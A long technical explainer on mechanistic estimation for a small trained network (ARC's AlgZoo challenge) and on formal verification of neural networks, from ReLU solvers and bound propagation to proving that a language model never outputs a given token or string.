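The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. Neuron 2 is the maximum before the newest number arrived, and neuron 4 is the amount by which the newest number raises it. On the sequence 2, 5, 3, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 2 and 5, and neuron 4 takes the values 2, 3 and 0, so their sum is 2, then 5, then 5.

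Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 is approximately the running maximum minus the newest number. Neurons 6 and 1 are similar, but neuron 6 leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. ARC calls this kind of maximum a leave-one-out maximum. It helps with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest value.

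A hand-built network with 22 neurons uses this idea throughout to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima, and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and the researchers could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built design. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons are densely connected to one another. Even the formulas for the five explained neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more for more complex neurons.

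ARC regards its explanation as incomplete because it does not yield an adequate estimate of the 95.3 per cent accuracy. It posted a challenge to design a method that estimates the accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the test averages the method's squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

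### Readers' attempts at the challenge

Two readers published partial analyses in the comments on ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Their inputs from the previous hidden state closely fit a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The fit accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation overall, but closer to 95 per cent in some subsets. The reader said they could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and had not studied most of the other neurons. The analysis also did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

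When the second reader, Martin Keane, replaced every input number except the two largest with zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. This suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors. He then found that the hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, so its angle encodes a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

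ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that this distinction matters to ARC because a dangerous behaviour might never appear in any sample. An estimate therefore must not assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated in a hundred runs. Winer admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step when only two numbers are non-zero. This makes the calculation linear for each pair of positions, but he was unsure whether it answered the challenge.

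No one appears to have published a solution as of early December 2026. ARC has made progress on a different problem, estimating the average output of networks with random weights. Hilton (2026) reports beating sampling on that problem in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, but expects trained networks to be much harder. The prize contest set up in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) also concerns random networks. The claim that some mechanistic estimate can always match sampling is still a conjecture, according to *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026).

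### Explaining a network and verifying a property

It may still be possible to verify something about the 432-parameter network, even though attempts to explain it have failed, because explanation and verification have different standards. An explanation, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the term, may assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a connection, just as we might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating them as random. ARC accepts that later discoveries can overturn such a conclusion. A proof has to cover every possible interaction between the parts, including incidental ones, so ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large neural networks.

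How hard a proof is also depends on the property. That the 432-parameter network is always correct is easy to refute, because it errs on about one sequence in 21 and a hundred random runs will almost certainly include a counterexample. Other claims about it are true and easy to prove. For example:

for every sequence x and every c > 0: the network gives the same answer for cx as for x.

Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0 and there are no biases, multiplying all the inputs by c multiplies the hidden state by c at every step. This also multiplies the logits by c, so the highest one remains the highest. The proof covers every network in the family, whatever its weights, and would also work with a billion parameters.

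Keane's experiment suggests a more informative claim, that the network is correct whenever two of the ten numbers are positive and the rest are zero. His 100 per cent result came from running the network, which does not prove the claim. A proof could check each of the 45 pairs of positions separately, and the scaling property lets us consider only pairs of numbers that add up to 1. For each pair of positions, those inputs form a line segment. A program can follow the segment from one switching point to the next and compare the logits at both ends of each linear piece. If Hanin and Rolnick's result for random networks applies roughly here, a segment has perhaps hundreds of pieces, which a computer can check almost immediately. The claim would probably need to exclude numbers that are nearly equal or nearly zero, where the trained network may fail as the ten-parameter one does. This method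 would not require us to understand what any of the sixteen neurons represents.

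## Proving properties of small networks with solvers and bounds

Verification software takes a network's weights, a set of possible inputs and a property to check, and does not need an explanation of how the network works. It relies on two basic procedures. The exact procedure splits the problem into cases that fix each ReLU as on or off, and solves each case. The approximate procedure computes ranges that are certain to contain the network's values. The leading tools combine the two.

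### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This network computes the absolute value of x, so for inputs from −1 to 1 the output is at most 1. To prove that, a solver looks for an input that breaks the claim. It writes u and v for the values of the two neurons and lists everything a counterexample would have to satisfy:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
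- u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x)
- y = u + v
- y > 1

Apart from the ReLUs, all of these constraints are linear. The same is true of larger ReLU networks, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) observes, and standard linear programming algorithms handle linear constraints easily. The solver therefore replaces each ReLU with its two cases. For the first neuron, either x ≥ 0 and u = x, or x ≤ 0 and u = 0. Two neurons give four combinations:

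- both on: x must be 0, so y = 0;
- only the first on: y = x, which is at most 1;
- only the second on: y = −x, which is at most 1;
- both off: x must be 0, so y = 0.

No combination allows y > 1, so the claim is true. In exact arithmetic, this procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

Proofs are difficult because the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs doubles with every neuron. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, but a solver can often avoid checking most of them.

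*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. It first solves the linear constraints alone, ignoring the connection between each neuron's input and output. In the example, it might find x = 0, u = 2, v = 0 and y = 2, which satisfies every linear constraint, but u should be 0. The solver then tries to repair the mismatch. Changing u to 0 makes y too small, and changing x to 2 takes it outside the domain. When repairs like these keep failing, the solver splits that ReLU. Many neurons never need a split, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). *DeepSafe* (2017) attributes the method's speed to the number of ReLU constraints it can safely ignore.

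### Passing ranges through the layers

Bound propagation doesn't split the problem into cases. Its simplest form computes an interval that contains each neuron's value. If x is between −1 and 1, so is −x, and both neurons have values between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that y is at most 1. The sum could equal 2 only if both neurons equaled 1 at the same time, which doesn't happen for any value of x.

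Splitting the domain at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between -1 and 0, the neurons swap roles, and y is again at most 1. Together, the two interval calculations give the true bound of 1.

Linear bounds can give the same answer without a split, because they record how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between a and b, where a is negative and b is positive. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph is never below the graph:

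ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

For the range from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals. In a deeper network, the program substitutes these linear bounds one layer at a time until the bound on the output depends only on the inputs. It can then directly compute the largest value of that linear expression over the box of inputs.

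Any line cz with a slope c between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the bound on the output is y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that improves the bound.

### Branch and bound

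Linear bounds are not always tight enough. For Bollig's untidy network g, with both inputs between 1 and 10, intervals gave an upper limit of 19.74, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 11. Branch and bound proves it in three steps.

1. Calculate linear bounds. The first two neurons are always on, so they are already linear. The input of the third runs from −9.27 to 9.27, and replacing its ReLU with the upper line gives g ≤ 0.495x₁ + 0.498x₂ + 4.57. The largest value of this expression is about 14.5, which is better than 19.74 but still not below 11.
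2. Split the third neuron. If it is on, g = 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07. If it is off, g = −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07.
3. Calculate the bounds again in each case. They are 10.01 and 10.04, and both are below 11.

The proof needed two cases instead of the eight that three neurons could produce. If the program had failed to prove one of them, it would have split that case further. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The choice of neuron matters because splitting either of the first two would not have helped here. A program can also split the range of an input, as in the absolute-value example, which works best when there are few inputs.

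The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It calculates bounds for many pieces at once on a graphics processor. The β refers to a technique that accounts for earlier splits when calculating new bounds. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added a step that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain that cannot contain a counterexample. They report that this reduced the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

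Other tools combine the same ideas differently. NeuralSAT records each combination of cases that leads to a contradiction, so it doesn't try that combination again. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, many-sided shapes that preserve some of the relations between neurons, and carry them through the layers. Several tools begin with a quick search for counterexamples, because a few thousand trial inputs may refute the claim and make a proof attempt unnecessary.

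### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. Each also has five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest output.

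The researchers wrote ten properties. The standard benchmark checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original work, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

By 2025, three tools could solve all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. One of the tools, nnenum, runs on ordinary processors and proved some properties in about 1.5 seconds.

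All these properties concern individual pieces of advice, not the moving aircraft that Bak and Tran analysed. Sasaki et al. describe a separate competition that covers networks together with the systems they control.

### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions show

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2025, the main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 problems. The leading tools were:

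- α,β-CROWN, which solved 2,575 problems (95 per cent);
- NeuralSAT, which solved 2,437 (90 per cent);
- PyRAT, which solved 2,092 (78 per cent).

A problem counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The total depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the problems. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 92 per cent of the remaining problems.

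The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks from Kaulen and colleagues. The last two belong to a second track for benchmarks that fewer teams chose.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
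| ACAS Xu | aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

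How hard a problem is depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN solved every problem about VGGNet-16, which is slightly larger than GPT-2 small, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with under 80,000 parameters. This is partly because of how the problems were chosen. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the transformers, the designers removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

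The competition also provides evidence about soundness. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known answers as 100 properties, half of them true and half false. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs, gave 10 correct answers and 33 that the organisers penalised as incorrect. Tools based on bounds did much better but still made errors. On 50 properties that were all false, CORA certified 18 and NeuralSAT certified 12, while α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one.

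α,β-CROWN came first again in the 2026 competition, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems and now includes the vision transformers. Vibecheck is a new tool that combines most of the methods described above. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An AI-written verifier can evidently compete with tools that took years to develop, although a high score doesn't prove that its code is sound.

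The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a version of the specification language that can now express properties involving more than one network, or more than one run of the same network. Users can therefore state directly that a small network agrees with a larger one, or that raising an input never lowers the output.

### Why transformers are harder

An ordinary layer multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, and linear bounds pass through this operation without loss. Transformers contain three operations that are not linear even when every ReLU is fixed.

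The first is multiplication of variables. An attention score is a sum of products qk, where both q and k depend on the input. Suppose q lies between q₋ and q₊, and k between k₋ and k₊. Then (q − q₋)(k₊ − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives:

qk ≤ k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊

The right-hand side is linear, so a verifier can pass it on to the next layer, but the bound can be very loose. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the bound is 1 + q − k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the bound is 3, although the product qk is −1.

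Softmax is the second difficulty. Its proportions must add up to one, so raising one score lowers the proportions for every other position. Bounding each proportion separately ignores this dependence.

Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by a measure of their spread. The divisor depends on the input, so the vision transformer benchmark uses batch normalization instead, which applies fixed numbers once training has ended. Its models were also kept small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of brightness. Within 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

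### Tighter bounds on products

There is a second linear bound on qk, which Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use to improve on the first:

qk ≤ k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋

For ranges from −1 to 1, this is 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, where the original bound was 3, the new one is exactly −1. But the original is exact at q = −1 and k = 1, where the new one is 3. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be best, but the result would not be linear, and the number of combinations would grow exponentially through the layers.

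Their solution is to write the smaller of two bounds A and B with a ReLU:

min(A, B) = B − ReLU(B − A)

Verifiers already bound a ReLU from below by a line with slope c. Doing so here gives cA + (1 − c)B, a weighted average of the two bounds, which is linear. One version of the method chooses c with a simple rule, and another searches for the value that gives the best final result. In the example, c = ½ gives a bound of 1 everywhere, the best constant bound for the product.

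Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. In each of the 140 tasks per model, the vectors of selected words can move by up to ε, and the verifier looks for the largest ε at which it can prove that the label stays the same. The new methods gave more precise results than the leading earlier method on most of the 1,400 tasks, but they were slower.

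### An exact bound for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the softmax problem exactly. Given a range for each attention score, it finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of the resulting proportions. If all other scores are fixed, raising one score either only increases or only decreases the sum, so the lowest value must occur with each score at an end of its range. With K positions, this leaves 2ᴷ combinations of ends.

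If we sort the positions from smallest to largest weight, the best combination gives the first few positions their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. The verifier therefore only has to try K + 1 combinations, one for each place where the scores could switch from highest to lowest.

For example, if three positions have weights −1, 0 and 2, and every score lies between 0 and 1, the four candidates give sums of about 0.33, −0.15, −0.11 and 0.33, so the exact minimum is −0.15. Bounding each proportion separately gives −0.27, because it combines the highest possible first proportion with the lowest possible third one, and these require different middle scores.

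The researchers added this calculation to CROWN, the bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and tested it on small attention models that read each image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of patches. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images for which each method proved that no change of up to ε per pixel would alter the label.

| Task | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
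|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The improvement is large, but the rates fall quickly as the changes grow, and they are low even for ten digits. When the researchers added the layered network that normally follows attention and used pictures of clothing, the method raised the certified share at ε = 0.02 only from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent. At the same ε, the share certified on artificial attention problems fell as sequences got longer, from 18 per cent with 4 tokens to 0.7 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

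Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can improve on their softmax bound if it knows only a separate range for each score. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary together. Branch and bound can recover some of that information, but on small attention models it took 268 to 395 seconds per problem, while the new method took less than 0.1 seconds.

### What these proofs cover

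For networks with few input variables, a proof can cover every input the network might receive. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controller is valid in every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN proved six of the benchmark's 12 properties and refuted the other six. Results like these are the closest that existing work comes to proving that a tiny network behaves as intended on its whole domain.

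Most results for larger networks and transformers concern robustness around a single image or sentence. Such a proof shows that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, but it doesn't show that the label is correct or that the network is robust around any other image or sentence.

This limitation is more severe for text. In safeNLP, a separate language model converts each sentence into a vector, and the verified network only classifies the vector. One of safeNLP's two classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each proof covers a box around the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. The box contains infinitely many vectors, but most of them probably correspond to no sentence, and another rewording may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the model that produces the vectors.

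The sentiment models have the same limitation. Moving a word's vector a small distance might reach a close synonym or no other word at all. A single box covering every prompt would have to contain the vectors of the entire vocabulary at every position, and the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything. Covering the prompts one at a time is also impractical, because each robustness proof covers only one prompt and perhaps a few close variants.

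## When a language model can be said never to produce a token

That a language model never produces a given output can sometimes be proved for every prompt, unlike robustness, which is proved around a single prompt. Whether the claim can be true depends first on the decoding rule.

### Why plain sampling rules nothing out

Let h be the final hidden vector, which a language model computes at the last position just before its output layer. That layer stores one output vector wⱼ for each token j. If there are no biases, the token's logit is wⱼ·h, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax then gives token t the probability:

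pₜ = exp(wₜ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h) = 1 / Σⱼ exp((wⱼ − wₜ)·h)

In exact arithmetic, every token has a positive probability, so output exclusion is false for every token under plain sampling. It is also false for every string that fits within the length limit, because the string's probability is a product of positive numbers.

We can also calculate how small pₜ can get. The product (wⱼ − wₜ)·h is never larger than the length of h times the length of wⱼ − wₜ. If h has length at most R for every prompt, then:

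pₜ ≥ 1 / Σⱼ exp(R‖wⱼ − wₜ‖)

R is finite for most transformers because they apply layer normalization just before the output layer. A normalized vector with d entries has length at most √d, which is about 27.7 for the 768 entries of GPT-2 small. The fixed scales and shifts that follow can increase this length, but we can compute a new bound from the weights. *The geometry of LLM logits* gives the related result that if a transformer normalizes the input to each layer, its logits stay within a bounded set over all prompts.

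For a vocabulary of five tokens with output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.2, 0.1), the formula guarantees the fifth token a probability of at least 8.2 per cent if R is 1. The true minimum is about 13.6 per cent, because no single h is the worst case for all the differences. If R is 10, the guarantee falls to about one in 255,000.

### Decoding rules that can exclude a token

A token can be ruled out when the program discards some tokens before choosing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A mask removes tokens according to an outside rule.

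| Decoding rule | What we must prove at every step, for every prompt in the domain |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Exclusion is impossible |
| Greedy | Some other token has a higher logit than t |
| Top-k | At least k other tokens have higher logits than t |
| Top-p | The tokens ranked above t have a total probability of at least p |
| Mask | The mask removes t |

Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so temperature alone does not exclude any token. By convention, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy decoding is still widely used, although it tends to produce repetitive text.

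Truncation can exclude outputs without anyone intending it. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1. They used its default settings, which include a k of 20 and a p of 0.8, and a mask that permitted any well-formed number. They explored all possible outputs up to a length of four and found that negative numbers had zero probability. Plain sampling would have given the minus sign a nonzero probability, so the truncation must have removed it. This result covers only one prompt.

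### Tokens that can never win

Under greedy decoding, the output layer alone can sometimes exclude a token for every possible prompt. Suppose that wₜ is a weighted average of the other output vectors, with weights aⱼ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then:

wₜ·h = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·h)

If wₜ is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, the logit of t is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The set of all weighted averages of those vectors is their convex hull. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If wₜ lies strictly inside the hull, then for every nonzero h some other token has a higher logit than t. When h is zero, all the logits are equal.

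*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves this for language models. In its example, if the output vector for "America" lies inside the hull, the model cannot give the word a high probability even after "the United States of".

In the five-token example, the first four vectors are the corners of a square and the fifth lies inside it. If h is (a, b), the fifth logit is 0.2a + 0.1b, which is at most 0.3 times the larger of |a| and |b|. One of the other four logits always equals that larger value, so the fifth token never has the highest logit when h is nonzero, whatever prompt produced h and however many layers came before. If h is zero, all five logits are zero, and the fifth token is still not chosen if the program breaks ties by taking the first token on the list.

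This proof does not apply to sampling. When h is (1, 0), the five logits are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0.2, and sampling picks the fifth token about 19 per cent of the time. The token's highest probability over all possible h is about 21 per cent. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the fifth token when h is (1, 0), because it ranks second, and picks it 31 per cent of the time.

### A test that allows for biases

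Some output layers add a bias bⱼ to each logit, and the hull argument then fails. If the fifth token has a bias of 0.5 and the others have none, it has the largest logit when h is zero. A bias can therefore give a token inside the hull the largest logit, although Demeter and colleagues suggested that it would not.

Biases can also exclude a token at a corner of the hull. Suppose that every entry of h lies between −10 and 10, and the token at (1, 0) has a bias of −10. Its logit is then at most zero. When its logit is below zero, the token at (0, 1) or the one at (0, −1) has a higher logit, because at least one of the two has a logit of zero or more. When its logit is exactly zero, which happens only if the first entry of h is 10, another token always has a positive logit. This exclusion depends on the range of h, since the token would have the highest logit if h were (100, 0).

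Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, gave an exact test for both cases. Token t can win if some h satisfies:

(wⱼ − wₜ)·h + (bⱼ − bₜ) < 0, for every other token j

These conditions are linear in h, so a linear programming solver can look for a solution. To avoid solutions that are barely valid, the test looks for the largest ball of hidden vectors that satisfies every condition. It maximises the radius r subject to:

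- (wⱼ − wₜ)·h + r‖wⱼ − wₜ‖ ≤ bₜ − bⱼ, for every other token j;
- −100 ≤ hᵢ ≤ 100, for every entry of h.

If the solver finds a positive r, the token scores higher than every other token throughout that ball. If no positive r is possible, the token cannot score highest anywhere in the permitted range.

Rounding errors can affect the answer. The post *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* describes a similar test on GPT-2 that required a token's logit to exceed all others by a small margin. For one token, the solver found no solution with a margin of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. With a margin of 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ it returned a solution, but another token had a slightly higher logit at that solution. The post initially left out the biases, and its author later added a notice that a further bug had changed the conclusions.

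A certificate avoids the need to trust the solver. When no h at all lets token t win, there are always weights aⱼ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which:

Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ = wₜ and Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ ≥ bₜ

Anyone can check these by multiplication. For the fifth token in the example without biases, the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1 on (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) give exactly (0.2, 0.1).

### How often this happens in trained models

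Demeter and colleagues looked for words inside the hull in small language models with output vectors of 50 to 200 entries. They classified thousands as interior, but their method was approximate, and they had tuned it to flag at least 1,000 words in each model.

In 2022 Grivas and colleagues applied their exact test to 150 public models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for a hidden vector h at which it wins, and used the solver only if the search failed. Thirteen models, all translation models from one group, had tokens that could never win. These tokens were mostly fragments of garbled text, but one exception was "erecti", in a Bulgarian-to-English model. The results assume that the entries of h stay between −100 and 100, which the researchers checked on two models.

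None of the seven language models in the survey, which included GPT-2, had such a token. A proof that GPT-2 never produces a given token under greedy decoding would therefore have to use the rest of the network, not just the output layer.

Later work also found that such tokens are rare. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more transformer language models and found none. One reason is that the edge of the hull has room for more vectors in higher dimensions. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no interior tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 entries. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) includes a proof that two entries can be enough for any token to be the top choice, if the output vectors are suitably arranged. Grivas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*,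 describes a simple arrangement in which every output vector has the same length. If the vectors are distinct and there are no biases, each token is then the top choice when h points in the direction of its own vector.

According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), someone with access only to a model's outputs may also be able to identify its excluded tokens.

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) describe the output layer as dividing the space of hidden vectors into cells, one for each token. They note that current models typically have no output biases. A token that can never get the highest score has an empty cell. But a non-empty cell may still be unreachable from any prompt, because the earlier layers produce only some hidden vectors. Grivas suspects that this makes further tokens impossible to produce.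 An empty cell is therefore a sufficient condition for exclusion, but not a necessary one.

### Excluding a token does not exclude a string

People usually want to ban a piece of text, and a model can often write the same text with different tokens. If the vocabulary contains all the necessary pieces, "cat" can be written in four ways: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" and "c" + "a" + "t". A string of n characters can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so "password" has up to 128. GPT-2 has a token for every byte, so it can write any text one byte at a time. Longer tokens, such as "concat", can also contain the banned text.

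To exclude "cat" by blocking tokens, we would have to block at least one token in every sequence that spells it. One such sequence is the single letters "c", "a" and "t", so we would have to block one of those letters, which would affect many other words.

A user can also type the string in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and one successful copy disproves the claim that the model never produces it. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on short strings, then fell sharply beyond a length that differed between models. If a model copies well, the claim that no prompt can make it produce a given short string is therefore probably false. Excluding prompts that contain the string may not be enough, because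 a user could ask the model to join "ca" and "t".

Even so, most long strings are impossible under greedy decoding. Each prompt leads to exactly one output, so GPT-2's 50,257¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens can produce at most 50,257¹⁰ outputs. There are 50,257 times as many strings of eleven tokens, so at most one in 50,257 of those can follow a ten-token prompt. Meyer and colleagues prove a similar limit for prompts made of arbitrary vectors. With a stronger assumption about the model's numerical precision, they show that the number of possible outputs is finite even if prompts can be any length. But counting arguments cannot prove that a particular string is impossible.

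A string that greedy decoding never produces can still appear under sampling. Meyer and colleagues note that its probability is at most 50 per cent, because at some step it needs a token that is not the most probable one. They extend this limit to beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the one with the highest total probability, but it does not hold there. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, every continuation of A has a probability of at most 0.3, and B has one certain continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A, but a two-step beam search that keeps both options always returns the string that starts with B.

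Finally, Grivas notes that language models can paraphrase to avoid a token they cannot produce, although this is harder with names and identifiers. For example, a model banned from writing "two" can still write "2" or "one plus one". A program that tried to block a meaning would need a precise definition of it, and for some policies no program can decide every case correctly.

### Banning a string with an automaton

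Constrained decoding can exclude a string, whichever tokens the model might use to spell it. Before the model chooses each token, a separate program works out which tokens are allowed and gives the rest a probability of zero. The model then chooses from the tokens that remain, and the program updates its record of the text.

For a fixed string, this program can be a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. To ban "cat", it needs three working states, which record whether the output so far ends in "ca", in "c" or in neither. A fourth state means that "cat" has appeared. For each token, the program follows the automaton through the token's characters and blocks the token if it would reach the fourth state. Some of the decisions are:

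| End of the output so far | "t" | "at" | "ca" | "concat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | allow | allow | allow | block |
| "c" | allow | block | allow | block |
| "ca" | block | allow | allow | block |

The proof is by induction. The empty output does not contain "cat". If the output so far doesn't contain "cat", no allowed token can complete it, so the longer output doesn't contain it either. The argument works for every prompt, every set of weights, and any decoding rule that chooses only from the allowed tokens. A computer can calculate the full table in advance, which for GPT-2 would have three rows and 50,257 columns. The same method works for any finite list of strings, but the list has to include variants such as "Cat" and "CAT" if we want to exclude them too.

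A mask can leave the model with no token to generate. Iturbide and colleagues had GPT-2 write a number between 0 and 1, first keeping the 200 tokens with the highest logits and then removing any that broke the required format. In about 43 per cent of runs, no token was left at some point. They propose backtracking when this happens and blocking the choice that led to it. Applying the mask before truncating to the top 200 tokens also avoids the problem, if the mask always permits at least one token.

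### A guarantee about the wrapper

*Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) extended this method to rules that depend on more than spelling. Nine language models played chess against the program Stockfish, with and without a mask that allowed only legal moves. Without the mask, the models attempted an illegal move in 897 of 900 games. With it, they made no illegal moves in another 900 games, but they lost 898 and drew the other two.

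The networks were the same in both conditions. The mask guaranteed legal moves, but the models hadn't learned the rules and did not become good players. Similarly, a network behind a mask that bans "cat" may give the highest logit to a token that would complete the word, and the mask discards that token each time. Output exclusion is true of the combined system because G, the function from prompts to strings, includes the mask. It may be false of the same network under ordinary greedy decoding, and anyone who has the weights can run them without the mask.

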